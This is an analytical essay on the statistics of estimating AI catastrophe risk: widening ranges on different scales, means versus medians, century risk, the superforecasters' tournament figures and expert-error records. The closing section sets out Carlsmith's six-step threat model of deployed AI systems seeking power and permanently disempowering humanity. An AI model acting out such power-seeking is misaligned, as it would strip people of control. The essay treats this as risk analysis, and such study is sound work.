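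Statisticians who work with survival data can choose among these scales by generating many samples from a population whose survival rate they know and counting how often each method's range contains that rate. Shah cites work by Borgan and Liestøl (1990) showing that transformed ranges can do substantially better than raw ones in small samples. No comparable test exists for an estimate of AI catastrophe. The best available argument for log-odds over probit is that multiplying odds is easier to explain and check by hand. That is a fair reason to choose log-odds as a convention, but it is not evidence that 59 percent is a better upper bound than 39 percent.

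### The same estimate with a narrower range

The scale matters much less when the stated range is narrow. Suppose the central estimate is still 1 percent, but the range is 0.5 to 2 percent. The odds at the upper bound are then 99/49, or 2.02, times the odds at the center. Cubing that ratio gives 8.25, so the widened upper bound has odds of 8.25/99, or a probability of 7.7 percent. The lower bound becomes 0.12 percent.

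| Scale used for widening (k = 3) | Upper bound from a range of 0.2% to 5% | Upper bound from a range of 0.5% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 13% | 4% |
| Probit | 39% | 6.6% |
| Log-odds | 59% | 7.7% |
| Complementary log-log | 74% | 7.8% |
| Logarithm of probability | 125% | 8% |

The upper bound for the narrower range is between 6.6 and 8 percent with every method except the raw scale. The objection that the choice of scale determines the result is therefore strongest for ranges that are already wide, whose widened bounds reach the middle of the probability scale. Shah's survival data fit this pattern, since log-odds would have given an upper bound of 11.4 percent for the risk of death, close to the 11.8 percent from the scale Shah used.

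The stated range has a larger effect than the choice between log-odds and probit. With log-odds and k = 3, raising the stated upper bound from 2 to 5 percent raises the widened one from 7.7 to 59 percent. Even with k = 4, the narrower range reaches only 14 percent, less than the wider range reaches with k = 2. This gives estimators an awkward incentive to understate their uncertainty, because a candid range can become so wide that it excludes very little, while an understated one produces a result that looks useful. If the narrower range came from greater overconfidence, it would need a larger k, but an analyst cannot tell from the two sets of bounds alone whether it did.

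*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* tries to reduce this problem by starting with the range a person gives before trying to correct for overconfidence. It assumes that intuitive 50% ranges contain the truth only a third of the time, so on a normal curve they need to be widened by a factor of about 1.56. But the post also quotes a 1969 article by Alpert and Raiffa on training people to assess probabilities, which found that results varied too much between people and between questions for simply telling people to widen their ranges to be adequate advice. Jon Baron, who commented on the idea before it was posted, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently and thought that some psychological methods of asking for ranges might help a lot more. For the 1 percent estimate, a better way of asking for the original bounds could easily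 matter more than the choice between log-odds and probit.

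## A one-in-a-thousand annual risk and what it implies over a century

The 1 percent estimate covered a whole century. Suppose an analyst instead gives an annual risk of 0.1 percent, with a range of 0.01 to 1 percent. The central estimate is ten times smaller, but its range is proportionally wider, with an error factor of 10 instead of 5. Calculating the risk over a century requires combining a hundred years of annual risk, and the result depends heavily on which annual figure is used.

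### The shortcut for small probabilities

For small probabilities, the widened upper bound is roughly the central estimate times f^k, where f is the error factor. With a central estimate of 0.1 percent, f = 10 and k = 2, this gives 0.1 percent × 10², or 10 percent. The exact figure is 9.3 percent.

With k = 3 the shortcut gives 100 percent, and with k = 4 it gives 1,000 percent. The shortcut fails because it treats odds as a probability. Converting the odds to probabilities gives 1/2, or 50 percent, for k = 3 and 10/11, or about 91 percent, for k = 4.

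| k | Central estimate × f^k | After the repair | Exact upper bound | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as stated) | 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 51% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1,000% | 91% | 91% | 0.00001% |

The 1 percent estimate, with its range of 0.2 to 5 percent, had upper bounds of 21.5, 59 and 88 percent for the same three values of k. With k = 4, the estimate that started ten times lower ends with the higher upper bound. Its error factor is twice as large, and widening raises the ratio between the two error factors to about 2^k, which is 8 for k = 3 and 16 for k = 4. The ratio therefore overtakes the tenfold difference in the central estimates somewhere between k = 3 and k = 4.

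### What widening does to the mean

The central estimate stays at 0.1 percent as the range widens, but the mean changes. Calculating the mean requires a full distribution, usually a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with the upper bound 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The mean probability has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by averaging over many points along the curve.

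| k | Mean for 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) | Mean for 1% (range 0.2% to 5%) | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as stated) | 0.26% | 1.6% | 6 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 12% | 15% | 1.2 |

One of these estimates is for a year and the other for a century, but the widening rule ignores the period. With k = 3, it turns two central estimates that differ by a factor of ten into means that differ by less than a factor of two. These means depend much more on k than on what the two estimators believed.

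With k = 2, the highest 5 percent of the distribution supplies about 70 percent of the mean. The mean also has a floor that doesn't depend on assuming a normal curve. There is a 5 percent chance that the risk is at least as high as the upper bound, so the mean must be at least 5 percent of the upper bound, even if the risk is zero in every other case. This floor is 0.46 percent for k = 2, more than four times the central estimate, and 2.5 percent for k = 3.

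A draft forum post, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, takes the same effect to an extreme. A journalist presses a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation that someone will shut down. The cosmologist has no idea, so he spreads his belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 10^−100 to 1. His median is 10^−50, but his mean is 1 in 230, and the journalist prints the mean as his prediction. About nine tenths of that mean comes from the 1 percent chance he gave to a risk above 10 percent.

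The post's author doubts that anyone should act on such a mean. Suppose a machine could remove the danger of shutdown forever, but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. If the cosmologist goes by the mean, he should switch it on, because it would cut the risk more than fourfold, but the author would refuse. A commenter replies that a distribution over probabilities does collapse to a single probability, its mean, and that the fault lies in the distribution. The cosmologist picked 10^−100 as his lowest value for no good reason, and the mean depends on that choice. It would have been twice as high if he had stopped at 10^−50.

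The commenter's argument is stronger, and it also applies to widened ranges. The 5 percent chance of an annual risk above 51 percent came from multiplying by 3, not from anyone's judgment. An estimator may well reject that figure, since it means a one-in-twenty chance that catastrophe is more likely than not in any given year. If she does, she should also reject the mean of 6.6 percent.

### From one year to a hundred

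Suppose the annual risk p stays the same for the whole century, but nobody knows which value in the distribution it has. For any given p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

The central estimate of 0.1 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent risk over a century. This is the median century risk, because a higher annual risk always means a higher century risk. Widening the distribution does not change it. The mean annual risk for k = 2 is 2.0 percent, which gives 87 percent over a century. For someone who holds the widened distribution, however, the probability of catastrophe over the century is about 28 percent, which comes from calculating the century risk for every possible annual risk and averaging the results.

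| Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the central estimate as the annual risk | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Using the mean as the annual risk | 23% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Averaging over the whole distribution | 17% | 28% | 35% |

The annual mean gives far too high an answer for the century because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. An annual risk of 5 percent already makes a catastrophe 99.4 percent likely within a century, so raising the annual risk to 50 percent adds almost nothing. But 50 percent counts ten times as much as 5 percent in the annual mean, so very high values raise the mean much more than they raise the risk over a century.

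*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves how large this gap can be. It covers systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where even one failure in a working lifetime is too many and the chance of failure each time the system is used is fixed but unknown. For a given mean failure probability, the chance of surviving is lowest when the failure probability is certain to equal the mean, and highest when the system is either perfect or sure to fail on first use.

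Applied to a mean annual risk of 2 percent, their result puts the century risk anywhere between 2 and 87 percent:

- If the annual risk is certainly 2 percent, the century risk is 87 percent.
- If it is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent, the century risk is 49 percent.
- If there is a 98 percent chance that it is zero and a 2 percent chance that catastrophe is certain in the first year, the century risk is 2 percent.

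### When a wider range means a lower risk

Strigini and Wright also proved a more general theorem: moving two portions of any failure-probability distribution apart, one up and one down, while keeping the mean the same always raises the chance of surviving more than one trial. In one of their examples, the first system has a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and a very narrow distribution, while the second has a mean of 1 in 100 and a distribution close to "perfect or hopeless". The first survives 1,000 uses with probability 0.905 and the second with probability close to 0.99, so the second is almost ten times less likely to fail during those uses even though its mean failure probability is a hundred times higher.

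This contradicts the usual advice about caution. Strigini and Wright quote a US handbook on reactor risk that treats a wider distribution as the conservative choice. They also imagine a regulator and a manufacturer who agree on the mean failure probability of a new system. The regulator, worried about overconfidence, insists on a wide range around that mean. If the regulator then uses that range to calculate the chance of an accident-free lifetime, the intended precaution makes the system look safer. In that situation, an expert who exaggerates her uncertainty is more of a concern than an overconfident one, who errs on the safe side.

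Widening on the log-odds scale avoids this result only because it keeps the median fixed and lets the mean rise. For the 0.1 percent estimate, k = 2 raises the mean annual risk from 0.26 to 2.0 percent and the century risk from 17 to 28 percent. If the analyst widened the curve by the same amount but kept the mean at 0.26 percent, the median would have to fall to about 0.007 percent a year, and the century risk would drop from 17 to about 8 percent.

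So the same k can raise the century risk by more than half or cut it by half, depending on whether the analyst holds the median or the mean fixed. This is a problem because people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe often do not say which of the two they are giving. A forecaster who offers 1 in 1,000 as the odds at which she would bet on a catastrophe this year has given a mean. An analyst who treats her figure as a median and widens around it raises her estimate of this year's risk, by a factor of 20 if k = 2. This recalibrates her estimate, and a record of ranges that were too narrow does not justify that.

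The theorem applies only when "broader" means moving portions of the probability apart while keeping the mean fixed. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can still give different chances of survival. The theorem also covers only a single unknown number. For two components that fail independently but whose failure probabilities are both uncertain, Strigini and Wright found that using the means can err in either direction. Finally, the theorem depends on counting only the first failure. The expected number of failures depends only on the mean, so for smaller, repeatable AI disasters, a mean of 2 percent a year implies an average of two per century, however wide the distribution.

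### What a quiet year rules out

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence about a fixed annual risk. To account for it, the analyst multiplies the weight of each possible value p by 1 − p, the chance of such a year if p is right, and rescales the weights to add up to one again. Before rescaling, a value of 50 percent loses half its weight, while a value of 0.1 percent loses a thousandth. The effect on the 0.1 percent estimate widened with k = 2 is as follows.

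| | At the start | After 1 quiet year | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.093% | 0.07% |
| Mean | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Upper bound | 9.3% | 6.8% | 2.9% |

A single quiet year hardly moves the median but lowers the mean by more than a quarter. In the San Francisco earthquake example, ten quiet years did little to distinguish 2 percent from 8 percent, because a quiet year is unsurprising at either value. A widened range includes some values high enough to make a quiet year surprising. The new upper bounds already reflect the evidence, so an analyst who multiplied them by k again would undo the reduction from the quiet years.

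This is also why the 28 percent is not spread evenly over the century. About a third of it falls in the first ten years. If the catastrophe has not happened by then, the annual risk is probably one of the lower values. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, another forum post, makes the same point with a cruder distribution, in which the risk of extinction per century is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century but only 1/3 in the second for a civilization that survives the first. In economics, Martin Weitzman reached a similar result, that someone unsure which constant rate to use for discounting the future should apply the lowest possible one to the very distant future. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) extends his work.

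An analyst can use only the years after the estimate in this way, because someone who estimated 0.1 percent in 2026 already knew that AI had not caused a catastrophe by then and presumably took that into account.

### Systems that change every year

These figures assume that the annual risk stays the same for a hundred years. At the opposite extreme, each year's AI systems would bring a new risk, drawn independently from the same widened distribution. A year without catastrophe would then be no evidence about the next year's risk, and the chance of catastrophe over the century would be 87 percent, the same as if every year carried the distribution's mean risk. If the risk is redrawn once every ten years, the chance over the century is 63 percent. With a fixed risk, raising the inflation factor k from 2 to 3 only increases that chance from 28 to 35 percent, so the assumption about how risk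 carries over from year to year matters more here than the choice of k.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how far a safe record carries over after a change. They consider a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The car is unchanged, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The researchers calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with these assumptions. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter resembles summer.

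With AI, both the system and its surroundings change. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim should name the version it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a language model, these include changes to its weights, its instructions and the documents it can retrieve. A shift in what people use it for can also undermine the old evidence. Zhao is writing about ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to billing questions, which happen often enough for testers to count them. Nobody can test each new model for catastrophe that way.

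The assumption that next year will be no worse is also much harder to defend for AI than for a car in summer. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that counting deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but the count would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, assumes in its additive-risk version that the hazard never falls as technology advances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an illustrative scenario in which a rapid 18-month takeoff has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If the danger is concentrated like that, a constant annual risk is the wrong description, and many quiet years beforehand offer little reassurance.

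Years without failure can sometimes build confidence step by step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for a new type of aircraft. At first, regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Six months without failure then support confidence in the next six, when the fleet will be larger. This depends on the aircraft being of the same type in both periods, and on exposure growing gradually enough for the earlier evidence to support each increase.

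When a system's design changes, *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends starting from the old system's reliability and asking experts how much the change will affect it. Experience with the new design would eventually correct a bad starting point, but engineers rarely collect enough of it in time. For AI, this would mean asking someone each year how much riskier the latest systems are than the previous ones. The answer would have its own range, which might also need widening.

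## The superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of AI extinction

The examples so far all started with a range that an analyst could multiply, but many published estimates of AI risk have no such range. One is the 0.38 percent estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100, which comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022.

### The tournament

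The tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of it with FRI, counts 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made their forecasts privately, then discussed them online in teams and revised them. FRI paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

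Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2100 for having been right about extinction. For questions beyond 2030 the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Rose Hadshar reports the resulting medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive ("extinction") | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
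| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years ("catastrophe") | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts had not materially changed each other's minds in four months of argument. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the experts' fell from 6 to 3 percent. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

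### A margin of error for the median

The tournament report's 95 percent confidence intervals are narrow. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noticed that the superforecasters' upper bound for extinction from any cause was only twice their lower bound. Another explained that the intervals are for the group's median forecast and don't include each forecaster's own uncertainty.

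If all 88 superforecasters who answered the AI question had written exactly 0.38 percent, while each privately thought the risk could be anything from 0.01 to 10 percent, every sample drawn from them would have the same median. The confidence interval would therefore have zero width, and multiplying it by 2, 3 or 4 would leave it at zero. A confidence interval also shrinks as the group grows. Four times as many forecasters would roughly halve its width, even if each were as unsure as before.

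An analyst who overlooked this could mistake an exaggerated margin of error for a survey for a cautious range around the risk of extinction. For example, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent. An interval centered there on a ratio scale, with an upper bound twice its lower bound, runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent. Widening it in log-odds with k = 3 gives about 0.35 to 2.8 percent.

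The spread between forecasters is much larger. A forum post, *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, converts each participant's AI extinction forecast to an annual risk and finds that the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th. Over the whole period from 2023 to 2100, the middle 90 percent of forecasts run from about one in a million to 37 percent. The post leaves out seven participants who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so averaging or widening on that scale cannot accommodate these answers.

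This spread is no substitute for a stated range either, because it depends on who takes part. FRI's next study shows how much. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it, and the participants spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the start the sceptics' median was 0.1 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent. By the end, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. (These are probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction.)

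The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly reflects its recruiting. Perhaps no one in the study believed the risk was between 0.1 and 25 percent. If an analyst treated the two medians as the ends of a range, its center in log-odds would be 1.8 percent, far from both medians. Part of the gap also concerns timing. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent.

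### A record of errors in single numbers

Without a stated range, k has nothing to multiply. The analyst instead needs a record of how far single estimates have been from the truth. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, compiled such a record from earlier studies on subjects such as nuclear engineering, volcanoes and dams. The record includes 529 expert estimates of 67 probabilities and frequencies whose true values later became known, for example the chance that an attack on a computer system would succeed.

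They divided each true value by the estimate, so a ratio of 10 means the estimate was ten times too low, and a ratio of 0.1 means it was ten times too high. In 90 percent of cases the true value lay between 0.02 and 36 times the estimate, and in 80 percent it lay between 0.08 and 7 times. Estimates of physical quantities such as masses and times were more accurate, with the true value between 0.165 and 9.84 times the estimate in 90 percent of cases.

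An analyst would also get a factor of 36, for a small probability, by widening a stated error factor of 6 with k = 2. Multiplying 0.38 percent by 36 gives about 14 percent, but multiplying the AI experts' 3 percent by 36 gives 108 percent, which is impossible. As before, multiplying the odds instead and converting back fixes this. For 3 percent the odds are 0.0309, so the new odds are 1.113 and the probability is 1.113/2.113, or 53 percent.

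| Method | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × 0.02 and × 36 | 0.008% to 14% | 0.06% to 108% |
| Odds × 0.02 and × 36 | 0.008% to 12% | 0.06% to 53% |
| Odds × 0.08 and × 7 (80 percent range) | 0.03% to 2.6% | 0.25% to 18% |

A 5 percent chance that the risk is at least 12 percent adds at least 0.6 percentage points to the mean by itself, so the superforecasters' mean is higher than their central estimate of 0.38 percent.

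Applying the same factors to the odds widens the sceptics' median of 0.1 percent to a range of 0.002 to 3.5 percent, and the concerned group's median of 25 percent to a range of 0.7 to 92 percent. The ranges overlap between 0.7 and 3.5 percent. The medians differ by a factor of 250, but if the true probability lies in that overlap, neither group's error would be unusual compared with experts' past errors.

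Where an upper bound exceeded one, Mosleh and Feldman dropped it and kept a lower bound, 0.087 times the estimate, which the true value should exceed in 90 percent of cases. For the AI experts, this gives "at least 0.26 percent" and no upper bound. The data support this result, but it is useless to a regulator who needs to know how high the risk might be. Multiplying the odds instead gives an upper bound, but it assumes that errors in odds follow the ratios they found for probabilities. That is nearly true for small values, but it is a guess for the experts' upper bound of 53 percent.

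The record also provides less evidence than 529 independent estimates would. The 67 quantities fall into nine topics, and Mosleh and Feldman gave each topic equal weight, about 11 percent of the total. The worst 5 percent of underestimates could therefore all come from a single topic.

Another problem is that a factor of 36 is too low for small estimates. An estimate of 10 percent can be at most ten times too low, because the true value cannot exceed 100 percent. Only estimates below 2.8 percent can be too low by a factor of more than 36, so all the cases above that factor came from such estimates. If a third of the estimates were that small, then 15 percent of those small estimates, rather than 5 percent, were too low by more than that factor. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is also below 2.8 percent, so on this record its 95th percentile could easily be well above 12 percent.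 The published figures do not show how far above.

### Rare things and small estimates

Mosleh and Feldman also checked whether errors depended on the true value. When the true value was about one in 100,000, experts were at least twice as likely to overestimate it by a factor of two as to underestimate it by that factor. They were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction nearly 60 percent of the time. When the true value was about 0.1, they overestimated and underestimated by a factor of two about equally often, but larger errors tended to be underestimates. Experts were too low by a factor of five 16 percent of the time and too high by that factor 9 percent of the time.

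Even if experts overestimate rare risks, it doesn't follow that 0.38 percent is probably too high, because a small estimate can be of a risk that isn't rare. For example, experts might estimate 200 quantities, half with a true value of 0.1 percent and half with a true value of 10 percent, and get 90 right in each half. They give 10 percent for the other ten rare ones and 0.1 percent for the other ten common ones.

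| | Estimated at 0.1% | Estimated at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True value 0.1% | 90 | 10 |
| True value 10% | 10 | 90 |

Among these 200 answers, every error about a rare quantity (the first row) is an overestimate, while every error in a small estimate (the first column) is an underestimate. The true values behind the hundred small estimates average 1.09 percent, about eleven times what the experts said.

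We know the superforecasters' estimate but not the true value, so the relevant errors are those grouped by estimate. Mosleh and Feldman grouped errors by true value. Their results could show how far off the superforecasters are likely to be only if we also knew how common very small risks are among the things people ask experts about, and nobody knows that for existential risks. Their data are also sparse at this end of the scale, since only about a tenth of the true values, by weight, were 0.1 percent or less.

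### From 2 percent to one in 30 million

All of this assumes that 0.38 percent is what the superforecasters believed, and that they would have given about the same number if FRI had asked differently. A survey FRI ran alongside the tournament gives some reason for doubt. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the survey in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

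FRI recruited several hundred members of the public online, all college graduates. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. FRI then asked them again, this time for odds of the form "1 in x", and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities for comparison. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

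No correction based on past errors would have covered such a change. Multiplying 2 percent by Mosleh and Feldman's lower factor of 0.02 gives one in 2,500, which is still 12,000 times the second answer.

The survey changed both the answer format and the examples, and readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for elections and other open contests, and odds used for lotteries, so the format alone could raise or lower answers. Another suspected the examples, and Karger reported some evidence for this view. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people simply chose the lowest figure left. They may have meant only "very unlikely", not a particular number. High answers can be just as imprecise. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described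 herself as an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15 percent.

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected new wording to have a smaller effect on superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities, and on the experts because most had considered the question before. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the original was nearly six orders of magnitude. If new wording lowered the superforecasters' estimate by only three orders of magnitude, it would fall from 0.38 percent to about one in 260,000. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

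There is some evidence that skilled forecasters can handle small numbers. A study co-written by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, as reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained the most accuracy from precise figures when the probabilities were very small. But Friedman's example is the difference between 5 and 2 percent, and both are far larger than one in 30 million. The question of extinction by 2100 also differs from those used in the research program behind superforecasting. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the program was designed to help intelligence analysts and needed questions that would resolve quickly.

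FRI writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, then give them too much weight once asked about them. The institute has since been testing different ways of asking for such estimates. In an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, participants estimate risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning, so that researchers can check the answers each method produces. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people favored some methods over others, but he did not yet trust those results to hold up. Even a method that clearly works best for risks like lightning may not work for an event with no past cases.

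### Moving the central estimate

If the central estimate is biased, the remedy is to recalibrate it rather than widen the range around it. A common method multiplies the estimate's log-odds by a constant, usually written γ (gamma). A γ below 1 moves the estimate toward 50 percent, and a γ above 1 moves it toward 0 or 100 percent.

Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.1 percent has odds of 1 to 999. The square root of 999 is 31.6, so the new odds are 1 to 31.6 and the new probability is 3.1 percent. A probability of 1 percent becomes 9.1 percent.

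| γ | 0.1% becomes | 0.38% becomes | 1% becomes | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.38% | 1% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

These are new central estimates, so an analyst who uses γ = 0.5 claims that the risk is as likely to be above 5.8 percent as below it. An analyst who widens the estimate makes the weaker claim that there is a small chance the risk is as high as 12 percent.

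Research on forecasting supports moving estimates in either direction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews many studies in which individuals were mostly overconfident, which is a reason to use a γ below 1. It also cites studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is a reason to use a γ above 1. In the paper's own data, from a European Central Bank survey of economists, two forecasters predicted the same year's inflation in the same quarter of 2001. With hindsight, the best γ was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other.

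Averages are more consistent. Han and Budescu describe a tournament on world politics with more than 2,000 forecasters, in which a γ above 1 usually improved the combined forecasts, though a γ below 1 sometimes worked better. One explanation is that forecasters who feel they lack information stay closer to 50 percent than their evidence justifies. Averaging their forecasts preserves this caution, even though the group knows more than any of its members. A second explanation is that errors near the end of the scale have much more room in one direction than the other. If the right answer is 1 percent, a forecaster can be too high by 50 points but too low by only one.

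The figure of 0.38 percent is a group median, so applying the correction from this research would lower it, though it is unclear how far. Han and Budescu report that medians need less of this correction than means, and experts less than other people. The participants had also spent months reading each other's arguments, so their forecasts presumably contained less separate information for the correction to recover. Researchers could measure γ in the tournament on world politics because its questions had answers, but they have no outcomes from which to fit γ for an extinction forecast.

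The formula's result also depends on the anchor, the probability toward which a γ below 1 pulls an estimate. For a yes-or-no question, the usual anchor is 50 percent. Han and Budescu extend the method to questions with several possible answers, where the anchor is an equal share for each, such as 20 percent for five. If someone thinks of extinction as one of a thousand possible outcomes of the century, the anchor is 0.1 percent. Halving the distance from that anchor in log-odds lowers the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38 percent to about 0.2 percent, whereas with an anchor of 50 percent it rose to 5.8 percent. The same correction for overconfidence, with the same γ, can therefore raise the estimate fifteenfold or cut it in half, depending on the anchor, and the tournament's data give no reason to prefer either one.

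### How the forecasters fared on AI progress

The tournament's short-term questions test these forecasters more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These included four AI benchmarks, and progress on all four was faster than the participants had expected.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
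|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These misses suggest that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is too low, since people who expect slow progress will also expect less danger by 2100. But the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

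The participants' own answers can be used to estimate how much a mistake about the pace of AI should matter. After the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with the 0.225 percent they had given for AI extinction without it. For the AI experts, the figure rose from 2 to 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause, but raising 0.38 percent in the same proportion as the superforecasters' figure gives about 1.7 percent. That is a defensible correction for someone who is now confident that such AI will arrive by 2070. Halving the log-odds gives 5.8 percent, which is a much larger correction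 than the superforecasters' own reasoning supports for their error about progress.

However, the tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI extinction: 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Hadshar warns that the superforecasters scored highly by predicting one another, which may reflect how often they talk more than how accurate they are. Across the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in their own fields, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's risk estimates for 2100. The tournament record therefore gives no good reason to prefer either 0.38 percent or 3 percent.

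The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has, the case for raising the superforecasters' extinction estimate will be stronger, but only the part based on when such AI arrives. Their judgment that such AI, once it exists, would have a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 would still be untested.

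## A five percent estimate built by multiplying six steps

The superforecasters gave only a final number. When an estimator also publishes the steps behind a number, an analyst can either widen the probability estimate for each step and then multiply, or multiply first and then widen the product. The two procedures can move the mean in opposite directions.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. The feared outcome is that such systems permanently take control from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split the path to it into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

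- Such systems become possible and affordable to build: 65 percent.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway: 40 percent.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
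- The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95 percent.

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his 2021 estimate from five percent to more than 10 percent, without publishing new numbers for the steps. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He did not give a time period or a range. The 2021 estimate is still better for arithmetic because an analyst can see every number in it.

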